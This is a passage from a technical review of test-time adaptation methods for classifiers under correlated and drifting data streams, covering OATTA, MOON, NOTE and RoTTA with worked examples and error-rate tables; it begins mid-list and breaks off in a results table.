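3. OATTA multiplies the two class by class and rescales, so that p(c) is proportional to q(c) · π(c) / ρ(c).
4. It updates the matrix with the pair of raw predictions, the last one and the present one.

This is a recursive Bayesian filter, which uses the posterior from each step as the prior for the next. ρ(c) is the frequency of class c in the training data, which OATTA assumes is equal for all classes unless the user supplies the actual frequencies.

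Suppose the last corrected prediction was 0.9 car and 0.1 lorry, and the next image has the same class as the last one 95% of the time. The expected probability of "car" is then 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for "lorry". If the network now gives 0.4 for car and 0.6 for lorry, multiplying by these expected probabilities gives 0.344 and 0.084, and normalising gives a corrected probability of 0.80 for "car". If the network instead gave 0.95 for lorry, the corrected probability of "car" would be only 0.24, and the label would remain "lorry".

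The matrix is estimated with an exponential moving average that gives uncertain predictions less weight. Kim and colleagues update it with the raw predictions rather than the corrected ones. Otherwise, a high estimated probability that cars follow cars would produce more "car" labels, which would raise the estimate further. Unlike LAME, OATTA doesn't need a batch, and it can learn sequences such as "walking usually follows standing" as well as the tendency of a class to repeat.

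On a shuffled stream, the matrix can pick up accidental patterns. An optional gate guards against this with a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how well two expectations match the network's output: π, which uses the order of the stream, and π̄, a running average of class frequencies that ignores order.

Δ = log Σ q(c) · π(c) − log Σ q(c) · π̄(c)

With π at 0.86 for car and π̄ at 0.5, a frame that the network calls a car with probability 0.9 gives Δ = +0.45, and the ambiguous frame above gives −0.16. OATTA averages Δ over recent samples, subtracts a safety margin and converts the result into a weight λ between 0 and 1. The output is λ · p + (1 − λ) · q. If the order of the samples carries no information, the two expectations match and Δ stays near zero, so the margin moves the output towards the network's own prediction.

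Kim and colleagues measured how much order is needed by building streams from CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They varied the chance that the next image has the same class as the current one. The last column shows the average over five underlying methods, including the plain network and Tent, with the gate switched on.

| Chance of a repeat | Average length of a run | Change in accuracy (points) |
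|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no correlation) | 1.1 | −0.25 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 2 | +0.64 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | +1.57 |
| 0.90 | 10 | +3.73 |
| 0.98 | 50 | +6.35 |

The differences at 0.30 and below were not statistically significant. The gate nearly halved the gain at 0.98, which was 12.23 points without it. But it also reduced the loss on a fully random stream from 3.92 points to 0.15, which is useful protection for an operator who doesn't know the stream in advance.

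The natural streams came from five datasets: two sets of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, accelerometer readings of human activity, brain recordings of sleep stages, and tweets labelled by mood. The test streams came from cameras and people absent from the training data. Without the gate, OATTA improved accuracy in 72 of 75 comparisons, although these are far from independent because they reuse the same five datasets. The gains were small but fairly steady, averaging 1.49 points over the plain network. On the tweets, the smallest language model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.3%, while one of the sleep models gained less than 0.1 points. OATTA adds very little computation, about 700 operations per sample for ten classes, compared with 3.8 billion for a ResNet-50.

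Like LAME, OATTA depends on the source model. Kim and colleagues fitted a line to OATTA's gain against the network's original accuracy on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR10-C, and the line crossed zero at 48.2%. Below that accuracy, the matrix mostly records transitions between wrong labels. Gong and colleagues' ResNet-18 falls below 48.2% on five of the 15 corruptions. OATTA may also struggle with many classes, because a matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries to learn from a single stream. The image tests had at most 14 classes. Kim and colleagues also didn't include LAME among their five baselines, so the results don't settle whether using the order of samples adds much to using their similarity.

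### The same idea for vision-language models

CLIP and similar vision-language models classify a picture by comparing it with text. One encoder turns the picture into a vector, another does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a lorry", and the model picks the class whose text vector points in the most similar direction. Its predictions are called zero-shot because it needs no training on those particular classes.

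Several methods improve these predictions by grouping the images in a batch around a centre for each class. Each centre starts at the class's text vector and then moves towards the images assigned to that class. This works if the batch contains every class, but if it contains only a few, some images are wrongly assigned to absent classes. The centres of those classes then move towards the misassigned images, and the next round misassigns even more.

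StatA, which Zanella and colleagues published in 2025 for such imbalanced batches, ties each centre to its starting point with a penalty. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, show that a penalty of this kind gives a weighted average:

new mean = n / (n + a) · mean of the assigned pictures + a / (n + a) · anchor

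Here n is the number of pictures assigned to the class, with uncertain assignments counted as fractions, and a is the strength of the anchor. With a = 10, a class with 40 pictures takes 80% of its mean from them, a class with two takes 17%, and a class with none keeps its original mean. Schneider and colleagues' mixture of training and test statistics has the same form but applies to a whole channel. Because StatA keeps a separate mean for each class, a batch full of cars moves the mean for cars and barely changes the mean for lorries.

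StatA uses the same strength a for every class and picture. Huang and colleagues found that its accuracy varied with this value, so it needs tuning for each task. Their method, MOON, sets the strength from the data. It describes each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a normal distribution for vectors of length 1. The density is proportional to exp(κ · μ · f), where f is the vector representing the picture, μ is the central direction of the class, and κ measures how tightly the class clusters around μ. MOON's objective also includes both of LAME's terms, one for staying near the original predictions and one for agreement between similar pictures.

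MOON then weights each picture by 1 − H / log K, where H is the entropy of its prediction and K is the number of classes. A picture with the prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the first section would get a weight of 0.24, so it would hardly move any centre. A second weight, applied to whole classes, reduces the influence of those that the zero-shot predictions suggest are absent.

Huang and colleagues tested MOON on 11 datasets, using separate batches with few classes and correlated streams made with the Dirichlet method. Many competing methods did worse than unadapted CLIP, and some collapsed. Over ten such scenarios on ImageNet, MOON improved on CLIP by 13.2% and on the best competitor by 8.8%, while adding only 3.3% to CLIP's running time. These scenarios vary which classes appear and how they are ordered, so they provide evidence about correlation but little about drift from weather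 or other causes.

### Damaged features

All these methods start from what the frozen network has computed, and a severe shift can remove the evidence they need. In the earlier single-channel example, class A averaged 3, and the later layers classified positive values as A and negative ones as B. If fog lowers every value by 5, A averages −2 and the network labels about 98% of class A images as B. In a run of A images, almost all neighbours are then labelled B, so LAME changes the remaining 2% to B as well, and OATTA learns that B follows B. Recomputing the mean from a balanced batch would have repaired the channel completely.

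Low contrast is the clearest real example. LAME raised the error on the shuffled low-contrast images to 71.9%, while Gong and colleagues' network misclassified only 13.0% of them when it used test-batch statistics. The images still contained enough information to tell the classes apart, but the stored statistics kept the network from using it.

Boudiaf and colleagues themselves suggested combining correction with adaptation of the network. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes ROID, which does both. ROID changes the weights while repeatedly averaging them with those of the source model, and separately corrects the output for how common each class currently is. It estimates this by averaging the predictions over the batch and smoothing the average p̂ to (p̂ + s) / (1 + s · K). With K = 10 classes and an average of 0.70 for "car", s = 0.1 gives 0.40 and s = 1 gives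 0.15, close to the even share of 0.10. ROID uses a larger s when the batch looks balanced, so that the correction favours no class.

Combining methods doesn't always improve on using one alone. On Kim and colleagues' natural streams, Tent gained 0.45 points over the plain network and OATTA gained 1.49, but adding OATTA to Tent gained only 1.01. The largest gain, 2.39 points, came from adding OATTA to predictions averaged over several altered copies of each input, an averaging method that also leaves the weights unchanged.

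## 2022: normalising each sample and keeping a balanced memory (NOTE)

When a shift has damaged the features, a method has to repair the normalisation, but it can't rely on whichever images are in the current batch. Gong and colleagues showed that earlier methods failed on correlated streams and proposed NOTE (non-i.i.d. test-time adaptation), which has two parts. Instance-aware batch normalisation (IABN) adjusts the statistics separately for each image. Prediction-balanced reservoir sampling (PBRS) keeps a small memory of past images from different predicted classes, and the network adapts to this memory instead of the current batch.

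### IABN: correcting only the unusual part of the gap

An IABN layer stores a mean μ̄ and a variance σ̄² for each channel, as an ordinary BN layer does. When an image arrives, the layer also computes each channel's mean μ̃ and variance σ̃² over that image's L positions (64 for an 8 × 8 grid).

These values will differ a little from the stored ones even if conditions haven't changed, because one image is a small sample. To estimate how much they would differ by chance, Gong and colleagues treat the L values as independent draws from a normal distribution with the stored mean and variance. The sampling variances are then

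variance of μ̃ = σ̄² / L

variance of σ̃² = 2σ̄⁴ / (L − 1)

Their square roots, s_μ and s_σ, are the typical sizes of a chance gap. The layer multiplies each by a fixed width α to get a threshold λ, and then applies the soft-shrinkage function to the gap x:

ψ(x; λ) = x − λ if x > λ, x + λ if x < −λ, and 0 otherwise

corrected mean = μ̄ + ψ(μ̃ − μ̄; α · s_μ)

corrected variance = σ̄² + ψ(σ̃² − σ̄²; α · s_σ)

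The layer normalises the image with the corrected values and applies γ and β as usual.

For a channel with 64 positions, a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, s_μ is 1/8. With α = 4, the value Gong and colleagues use, the threshold for the mean is 0.5. An image with a mean of 0.3 stays below the threshold, so the layer uses the stored mean of 0. An image with a mean of 1.2 exceeds the threshold by 0.7, so the corrected mean is 0.7. For the variance, s_σ is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.71. A sample variance of 2 differs from the stored variance by 1, which exceeds the threshold by 0.29, so the corrected variance is 1.29.

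The second image still averages 0.5 after the layer subtracts 0.7 from it. An image with a mean of 5 would also end up with an average of 0.5. IABN therefore limits how far an image's average can lie from the stored mean, but doesn't remove the difference entirely.

When α = 0, the threshold is zero and the layer uses the image's own mean and variance, which is called instance normalisation. When α is infinitely large, the layer always uses the stored values, as ordinary BN does in a source model. Instance normalisation adapts fully to every change in conditions, but it sets every image's average to 0, which erases any class information the average carried. An α between these extremes keeps some of that information.

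In the earlier example of a channel with averages of 3 for class A and −3 for class B and a stored variance of 10, IABN with 64 positions and α = 4 puts A at +0.55 and B at −0.55. The signal is weaker than the ±0.95 of a balanced batch, but it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so a long run of A can't remove it.

IABN alone can't repair every shift. If fog lowers every value in this channel by 5, A averages −2 and B averages −8. Both are further from the stored mean than the threshold of 1.58, so both end up at −0.55 and the channel no longer separates them. One foggy image of A isn't enough to show that all the channel's values have shifted. The layer needs a new stored mean of −5, which it can only get from images that include both classes.

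### PBRS: a memory that a long run cannot fill

Reservoir sampling is a standard way to keep a random sample of a stream whose length is unknown. A memory of size N stores the first N items. After that, the t-th item enters with probability N/t and replaces a randomly chosen item in the memory. At any moment, every item seen so far has the same chance of being in the memory.

This spreads the sample over time but not over classes. If 60% of the images so far show cars, about 60% of the memory will too. PBRS adds a rule that balances the classes, using the network's predictions because it has no labels. For each new image, it does the following:

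1. It adds 1 to n(c), the number of images seen so far with the predicted class c.
2. It counts m(c), the number of images of each class in the memory.
3. If the memory has a free slot, it stores the image with its predicted class.
4. If the memory is full, it finds the class or classes with the most images in it.
5. If the new image does not belong to one of these largest classes, it replaces a random image from them.
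6. If the new image does belong to one, it enters with probability m(c)/n(c) and replaces a random image of its own class.

The last rule is reservoir sampling within a class. It keeps the number of stored images in the class from growing and still gives later images a chance to replace earlier ones.

The table shows how the contents of a four-image memory change over a stream of six cars, three lorries and a bus. The number after each letter is the image's place in the stream, and the random draws are only examples.

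| Image | Predicted class | What PBRS does | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Car | Fills the free slots | C1, C2, C3, C4 |
| 5 | Car | Enters with probability 4/5; the draw succeeds and C2 leaves | C1, C5, C3, C4 |
| 6 | Car | Enters with probability 4/6; the draw fails | C1, C5, C3, C4 |
| 7 | Lorry | Cars are the largest class, so C4 leaves | C1, C5, C3, L7 |
| 8 | Lorry | Cars are still the largest class, so C1 leaves | L8, C5, C3, L7 |
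| 9 | Lorry | Cars and lorries tie; enters with probability 2/3, the draw succeeds and L7 leaves | L8, C5, C3, L9 |
| 10 | Bus | Cars and lorries tie, so a random one of the four, C3, leaves | L8, C5, B10, L9 |

The memory ends with one car, two lorries and one bus. Plain reservoir sampling would keep 2.4 cars, 1.2 lorries and 0.4 buses on average, and would have a 60% chance of keeping no bus.

PBRS balances its memory by predicted class, so wrong predictions can unbalance it. If the network labels every lorry "car", PBRS treats lorries and cars as one class. If the network gives ten pictures of the same car ten different labels, PBRS stores them as ten classes.

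### Predicting each image at once and updating every 64

NOTE predicts each image as soon as it arrives, with a single pass through the network. IABN needs only that image and the stored statistics, so NOTE doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill.

After the prediction, PBRS decides whether to store the image. Gong and colleagues use a memory of 64 images, which matches the other methods' batch size, and update the network after every 64 new images. Each update has two steps:

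- The stored mean and variance of each channel move 1% of the way towards the values computed over the memory. This is an EMA with α = 0.01 (a different α from the width above).
- One optimiser step changes the affine parameters to lower the entropy of the predictions for the images in the memory, as in Tent.

A balanced memory addresses both problems that correlated batches cause, because the mean over the memory is close to the mean over all classes and the updates' effects on the class scores mostly cancel.

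The small EMA step protects the stored statistics from a bad memory but makes them slow to react. A stream of 10,000 images allows 156 updates, after which the stored mean has moved 79% of the way to its new value. In the fog example, the mean has to fall from 0 to below −2 before class A returns to the positive side, which takes 51 updates, or about 3,300 images, unless the changes in γ and β help sooner. IABN acts on each image immediately, so in many channels it removes part of the shift while the stored statistics are still adjusting.

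### Results on correlated streams

The table gives the error rates (%) of NOTE, the source model and the best earlier method on each correlated benchmark. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits corrupted in 15 ways.

| Benchmark | Source model | Best earlier method, correlated | NOTE, correlated | NOTE, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 16.1 | 11.8 (LAME) | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR10-C | 42.3 | 36.2 (LAME) | 21.1 | 20.1 |
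| CIFAR100-C | 66.6 | 49.6 (ONDA) | 47.0 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1 | 82.7 (LAME) | 80.6 | 70.3 |

On correlated CIFAR10-C, NOTE halves the source model's error, while test-batch statistics, Tent and CoTTA all raise it above 70%. Correlated ordering raises NOTE's error by only about one point on either CIFAR set. NOTE's lead on CIFAR100-C is much smaller, at 2.6 points over ONDA.

LAME still had the lower error on four of the 15 CIFAR10-C corruptions: brightness, snow, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. For JPEG compression, Gong and colleagues measured 16.4% with LAME and 26.4% with NOTE, hardly better than the source model's 26.8%. The source model was already fairly accurate on these four corruptions, which suits LAME. NOTE's advantage is largest where the source model fails. On contrast, for example, LAME left the error at 65.1% and NOTE lowered it to 7.6%.

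NOTE's weakest result is on ImageNet-C. Correlation raises its error by more than ten points, and it does worse than the source model on defocus blur (91.2% against 90.6%) and JPEG compression (76.6% against 71.7%). PBRS may be part of the reason. A memory of 64 images can't cover 1,000 classes, and once it holds 64 different predicted classes, any image whose predicted class is missing from the memory is added automatically. NOTE misclassifies four images in five here, so it may give many different labels to a run of 50 images from one class. Most of these images could then enter the memory, which would fill up with images from the last few runs.

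NOTE gives up some accuracy on shuffled streams in exchange for its robustness. On CIFAR10-C its error is 20.1%, compared with 17.8% for CoTTA, and on CIFAR100-C it is 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for Tent. When Gong and colleagues had the network adapt directly to each shuffled batch instead of the memory, the errors fell to 17.6% and 41.0%. On ImageNet-C, however, using the memory helped slightly, lowering the error from 71.7% to 70.3%.

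Gong and colleagues also tested NOTE on recordings kept in their real order, including rainy KITTI frames and two collections of human activity data. For HARTH, the network was trained on data from accelerometers on the lower backs of 15 people, then tested on activity recognition with data from accelerometers on the thighs of seven others. The source model's error was 62.6%. Using test-batch statistics raised it to 68.6%, while NOTE lowered it to 51.0%. For ExtraSensory, a set of smartphone recordings from everyday life, NOTE lowered the average error from 50.2% to 45.4%.

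NOTE's effect differed greatly between people, which the averages don't show. It improved on the source model for all seven people in HARTH, but for the person with the highest source error it only lowered the error from 86.2% to 84.8%, while Tent lowered it to 59.5%. In ExtraSensory, NOTE did worse than the source model for three of seven people, raising one person's error from 34.6% to 41.7%. Results for the same person also varied widely across the three runs, sometimes with a standard deviation above ten points.

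Each corruption stream contains only one kind of damage, a setting Yuan and colleagues class as correlated but stationary. The corruption results therefore don't show how well NOTE performs when conditions also change.

### What each part contributes

Gong and colleagues tested IABN and PBRS separately on the two CIFAR sets. In the IABN-only row, the network is trained with IABN layers and does not update during use. In the PBRS-only row, an ordinary BN network updates from the balanced memory. The table gives error rates in per cent.

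| Version | CIFAR10-C, correlated | CIFAR10-C, shuffled | CIFAR100-C, correlated | CIFAR100-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| IABN alone | 24.6 | 24.6 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| PBRS alone | 27.5 | 25.8 | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| IABN and plain reservoir sampling | 20.5 | 20.7 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| IABN and PBRS (NOTE) | 21.1 | 20.1 | 47.0 | 46.4 |

On CIFAR10-C, IABN alone accounts for 17.7 of the 21.2 points by which NOTE reduces the source model's error. The fairest baseline for the test-time updates is therefore the IABN network before any updates, which has an error of 24.6%. From that baseline, the updates remove another 3.5 points on CIFAR10-C and 7.5 on CIFAR100-C, much less than NOTE's total improvement over the source model.

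IABN helps most with corruptions that change a whole image's brightness range. On low-contrast images, it lowered the error from 66.1% to 8.8% without any updates, while PBRS alone reached 34.4%. Low contrast reduces the spread of values within each image, which IABN can measure directly. On Gaussian noise, the two parts alone had similar errors, 44.5% and 45.2%, and together they reached 34.9%. On JPEG compression, IABN barely changed the error (26.7% against 26.8%), perhaps because compression damages fine detail more than it changes channel means and variances.

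The case for balancing the memory by predicted class is weaker than the case for having one. On correlated CIFAR10-C, plain reservoir sampling had a slightly lower error than PBRS (20.5% versus 21.1%), but its results varied more between runs. On Gaussian noise, for example, its standard deviation was 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 for PBRS. With three runs each, a difference of 0.6 points in error doesn't show that either is more accurate.

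The near tie is probably because every class has the same number of images in the complete CIFAR10-C stream. A plain reservoir may hold only one or two classes at first, but after several runs its random sample covers most of them. PBRS should matter more early in a stream, or when some classes stay rare throughout.

On CIFAR100-C, PBRS did better than plain reservoir sampling by 1.2 points on the correlated stream and 1.9 on the shuffled one. Since the advantage doesn't shrink when the stream is shuffled, protection against long runs can't fully explain it. PBRS may also help by replacing its images more often. Over 10,000 images, a plain reservoir with 64 slots stores only about 390 different images. With 100 classes and 64 slots, at least 36 classes are always missing from the PBRS memory, and every image assigned to one of them enters. If the predictions are spread evenly over the classes,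 at least 3,600 images enter, so the updates draw on a much larger sample.

### Training with IABN, or adding it afterwards

NOTE requires more than a ready-made network, because Gong and colleagues build IABN into the network during training. For the CIFAR sets, they trained a ResNet-18 with IABN for 200 passes through the data. For ImageNet, they replaced the BN layers of a pretrained network and trained it for another 30 passes, or about 38 million images. An operator who has only the finished network, as is usual in TTA, can't do this training.

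Gong and colleagues address this objection in their appendix by swapping IABN layers into the trained model at test time. On correlated CIFAR10-C, the error was 27.1% with IABN alone and 24.9% with PBRS added, both well below LAME's 36.2%. They conclude that operators can use IABN without retraining.

On CIFAR100-C, however, swapping in IABN layers raised the error by about four points. PBRS had an error of 51.7% with the original BN layers and 55.9% with the swapped layers, compared with 47.0% for a network trained with IABN. The later layers had learned from values normalised in the ordinary way, and IABN changes those values even on undamaged images if their averages exceed the threshold. These results suggest that, for a network already trained with BN, the memory helps on both datasets but swapping in IABN layers helps only on CIFAR10-C.

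NOTE also needs a network with BN layers, a limitation that Gong and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't work with most transformers. PBRS could still choose images for a network without them, but IABN and the update of the stored statistics both require BN layers.

### The dispute over the width

Gong and colleagues warn that a very small α can remove useful features, but found that a good value was "not too sensitive" across their tests. They used 4 throughout, and it worked on several datasets. Neither their paper nor its appendix compares 4 with other values, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy would have dropped with 3 or 8.

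*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite view, calling IABN "highly sensitive" to the width, although its own method worked best with IABN on the corruption benchmarks. That method adds a small network that adjusts the classifier to the estimated frequency of each class. Park, Yang and colleagues used a width of 4 for both CIFAR sets and 8 for ImageNet-C and three other datasets, whereas Gong and colleagues had used 4 on ImageNet-C. They give no measurements alongside this criticism, and the different settings alone don't show how much accuracy depends on the width. Their source models also learned from data in which some classes were rare, so both teams may be right about their own experiments.

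There is some reason to expect sensitivity to α, because the threshold for the mean, α · σ̄ / √L, shrinks as the grid grows. With α = 4, it is 0.125 standard deviations of the channel for a 32 × 32 grid and a full standard deviation for a 4 × 4 grid. ExtraSensory windows contain only five readings, so the threshold is at least 1.8 standard deviations if the layer keeps no more than five positions. The same α therefore allows a much larger correction in some layers and datasets than in others.

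A large width can stop the layer from correcting for falls in variance. Variance can't be negative, so the gap on the low side is at most σ̄². If the threshold is at least that large, which happens when L − 1 ≤ 2α², the layer ignores every fall in variance, including one caused by low contrast. This affects grids of up to 33 positions with α = 4, and up to 129 with α = 8, which includes the common 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 sizes.

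The assumption that positions are independent adds to the uncertainty. If it held, the mean of an ordinary image would exceed a threshold of four standard errors only about 0.006% of the time. But neighbouring positions usually have similar values, so 64 positions might carry only as much information as 16 independent ones. The true standard error would then be twice as large, and about 5% of ordinary images would exceed the threshold. This similarity varies with the images and the layer, so a width that suits one dataset may not suit another, and an operator without labels has no direct way to check whether it does.

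## 2023: correlation and drift together (RoTTA)

Gong and colleagues tested NOTE on correlated streams with one kind of damage at a time, while CoTTA was tested on shuffled images with changing damage. Yuan and colleagues combined correlated images and changing damage in one test, practical test-time adaptation (PTTA), and proposed a method for it called RoTTA (robust test-time adaptation). RoTTA normalises with slowly updated statistics and keeps a class-balanced memory that favours recent, confident images. A student network learns from a teacher network's predictions on these images, and the newest ones count most.

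### The PTTA protocol

A PTTA stream made from CIFAR10-C or CIFAR100-C contains all 15 corruptions at severity 5, one after another. Within each corruption, the Dirichlet method with a concentration of 0.1 orders the images so that classes arrive in runs, which are redrawn at random for each corruption. The network must predict each batch of 64 images as it arrives, and it keeps its adapted state when the corruption changes.

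The stream has 150,000 images in about 2,344 batches, or about 156 batches per corruption. In the main test, it begins with motion blur, snow and fog and ends with pixelation, JPEG compression and impulse noise. Every method receives the same stream and starts from the same networks, which Yuan and colleagues took from RobustBench, a public collection of trained models.

Yuan and colleagues justify the protocol by saying that environments change gradually, but their stream switches abruptly between corruptions. At ten frames a second, one corruption would last nearly 17 minutes at full strength, and the next would start in the following frame. The gradual stream in the CoTTA tests, where each corruption rises and falls in severity, is closer to the gradual change they describe, although its images were shuffled.

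Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that similarity of class is only one kind of correlation and that RoTTA still needs testing in real-world scenarios.

### Robust batch normalisation

RoTTA replaces each BN layer in the trained network with a robust batch normalisation (RBN) layer, which requires no retraining. The layer stores a mean and a variance for each channel, starting with the source model's values. After each batch, an EMA with α = 0.05 moves these values towards the mean and variance of the images in the memory. The layer normalises every test image with the stored values, so the other images in the batch don't affect the prediction.

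The gap halves about every 13.5 updates, or 865 images. Closing 90% of it takes 45 updates, or about 2,900 images, a little under a third of the images in one corruption. NOTE moves its statistics by only 1% per update, so a fifth of the gap remains when the corruption ends.

In the earlier fog example, RBN needs 10 updates to bring class A back to the positive side if the memory already holds a balanced set of foggy images, compared with 51 for NOTE. But RBN doesn't correct anything until the first update after the change, while NOTE's IABN layers act on the first affected image.

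RBN takes its statistics from the memory because averaging over successive batches would correct the mean but not the variance. Suppose the batches alternated between only class A, with a mean of 3, and only class B, with a mean of −3, and each class had a variance of 1. The stored mean would stay close to 0, the correct value. The stored variance would fall to 1 instead of the correct 10, because no single batch contains both classes. Class A's mean would then be normalized to about +3 instead of +0.95. A memory that contains both classes gives the right variance.

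RoTTA is moderately sensitive to the choice of α. On CIFAR100-C, its error was 35.0% with α = 0.05 and 36.0% with either 0.1 or 0.01, but rose to 39.0% with 0.5 and 41.5% with 0.001. All these results come from one schedule, in which conditions change every 156 updates, and another value may work better on a stream that changes faster or slower. Yuan and colleagues call RBN "a naive solution" that requires a careful choice of α.

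### CSTU: a balanced memory that prefers new and confident images

The memory holds up to 64 images. Yuan and colleagues call the rule for filling it category-balanced sampling with timeliness and uncertainty (CSTU). The memory stores each image with its predicted class, the entropy U of that prediction and an age A. The age starts at 0 and rises by 1 with every further test image, so an image reaches age 64 one batch after it arrives.

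Age and entropy together give an eviction score:

H = λₜ / (1 + exp(−A / N)) + λᵤ · U / log C

N is the size of the memory, C is the number of classes, and both weights λ are 1 by default. A high score means that an image is old, uncertain or both. For each new image, CSTU does the following:

1. The teacher predicts the image's class and the entropy of the prediction.
2. CSTU compares the number of stored images in that class with a quota of N/C.
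3. If the class is below its quota and the memory has a free slot, CSTU stores the image.
4. If the class is below its quota but the memory is full, CSTU searches the largest class or classes for an image to remove.
5. If the class has reached its quota, CSTU searches only that class.
6. The image with the highest score in the searched classes leaves if it scores higher than the new one. Otherwise, CSTU discards the new image.

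With ten classes, the quota is 6.4, so a class stops growing when it has seven images. Suppose the memory already holds seven cars and another arrives. The table shows the new car and the three stored cars with the highest scores.

| Image | Age | Entropy | Age term | Entropy term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored car 1 | 128 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Stored car 2 | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
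| Stored car 3 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| New car | 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

CSTU removes car 3 to make room for the new car because car 3 has the highest score. Car 3 arrived only ten images ago, but its prediction was so uncertain that it scores higher than older cars with more confident predictions. If the new car had an entropy of 1.61, its score would be 1.20, and CSTU would discard the new car instead.

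The age term ranges from 0.5 to 1, and the entropy term from 0 to 1. A new image therefore can't replace a stored image of any age if the new image's entropy term is higher by 0.5 or more. This keeps out images with uncertain predictions, but it may also exclude most images at the start of a severe corruption, when nearly all predictions are uncertain.

PBRS, the memory rule in NOTE, samples evenly over the stream so far, which suits fixed conditions. But after ten equally long corruptions, only about a tenth of an even sample comes from the latest one. CSTU gives recent images priority. It also leaves slots empty when a class has reached its quota, so after a first batch of only cars it holds seven images, while PBRS would hold 64.

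Yuan and colleagues varied the two weights on CIFAR100-C:

| Weight of age | Weight of entropy | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 36.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 38.9 |

Without the age term, RoTTA does worse than the source model, whose error is 46.4%. Yuan and colleagues explain that some images with confident predictions then get stuck in the memory. An image with an entropy near zero stays until one of its class with even lower entropy arrives, by which time the stream may have moved on to other corruptions. Age matters more than entropy, since leaving out the entropy term raises the error by only 3.9 points.

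### Too few slots for 100 classes

With 100 classes, the quota is 0.64 images per class. A class is below this quota only if the memory contains none of its images, so CSTU stores at most one image per predicted class and at most 64 of the 100 classes. Once the memory is full, an image from a missing class can replace any stored image whose score is higher than its own. Yuan and colleagues also tested RoTTA on DomainNet, a larger dataset with 345 classes, where the memory covers fewer than a fifth of the classes at a time.

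The memory can still be useful at this size, because 64 images from different classes give much better estimates of the mean and variance than a batch from a few classes. But the single image that represents a class may be mislabelled or unusual, and the memory has no second image of that class to balance it.

The memory also lags behind changes in conditions. In *BP-TTA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise CSTU because the network adapts only to stored images, which may not reflect the current conditions. If fog begins during a run of cars, for example, CSTU quickly fills the car slots with foggy images, while the images of every other class still show the previous corruption. The statistics then mix the two conditions until the other classes return. Despite this weakness, *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) also uses CSTU.

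### A loss that gives old images less weight

CSTU puts class balance before age, so an old image can stay for a long time if its class doesn't reappear. Yuan and colleagues therefore also reduce the influence of old images on training. For each batch, RoTTA works as follows:

1. The teacher predicts the 64 images, and these predictions are the output.
2. CSTU updates the memory.
3. The teacher predicts a weakly altered copy of each stored image, which RoTTA only resizes and crops.
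4. The student predicts a strongly altered copy, with changes such as shifted colours and geometric distortion.
5. One optimiser step changes the student's γ and β so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.
6. The teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's.

The loss for one stored image is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, divided by the number of classes. RoTTA multiplies this loss by a weight that depends on the image's age and then averages over the memory:

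E(A) = exp(−A / N) / (1 + exp(−A / N))

The weight equals 1 minus the age term in the eviction score, so the same curve governs both:

| Batches since the image arrived | Age | Age term in the eviction score | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 192 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

An image's weight falls quickly because its age increases by one with each image that arrives. After one batch, its age equals the size of the memory, and it has about half the weight of a new image. After five batches, it hardly affects the training.

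This can undo much of the class balance. Suppose the last five batches contained only cars, and the memory holds seven cars with an age of 32 and 57 older images of other classes. Each car has a weight of 0.38, and each of the others has a weight of at most 0.007. The cars account for about 87% of the total weight in the loss, although they make up 11% of the memory. The normalisation statistics remain balanced because every stored image counts equally towards them.

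An unbalanced loss does less harm in RoTTA than in Tent, where entropy minimisation keeps raising the score of the leading class. RoTTA's loss stops changing the student once its predictions match the teacher's. The teacher may still be wrong about the cars, and old images of other classes then do little to counteract its mistakes.

The teacher also changes much more slowly than the statistics. It moves 0.1% of the way toward the student at each update, so it needs about 693 updates, or more than 44,000 images, to absorb half of a lasting change in the student. The statistics can therefore follow each new corruption, while the teacher's γ and β reflect several past ones.

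Yuan and colleagues tried six speeds for the teacher on CIFAR100-C. The default gave the lowest error, 35.0%. A step of 5% raised it to 44.8%, and a step of 0.01% raised it to 43.6%. With the 0.01% step, the teacher covers only about a fifth of the gap to the student over the whole stream, so its γ and β stay near their original values. Its error is not far below the source model's 46.4%, which suggests that most of RoTTA's gain on this dataset depends on learning γ and β and not on new statistics alone.

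RoTTA requires more computation than Tent. Once its memory is full, each batch takes two forward passes through the teacher, plus one forward and one backward pass through the student. Tent needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch.

### Average results

The table gives each method's average error (%). "Pseudo-labels" means training γ and β on the network's own predicted classes, with statistics from the test batch.

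| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 | 72.7 |
| Test-batch statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 | 77.3 |
| Pseudo-labels | 82.9 | 88.9 | 95.5 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 | 81.9 |
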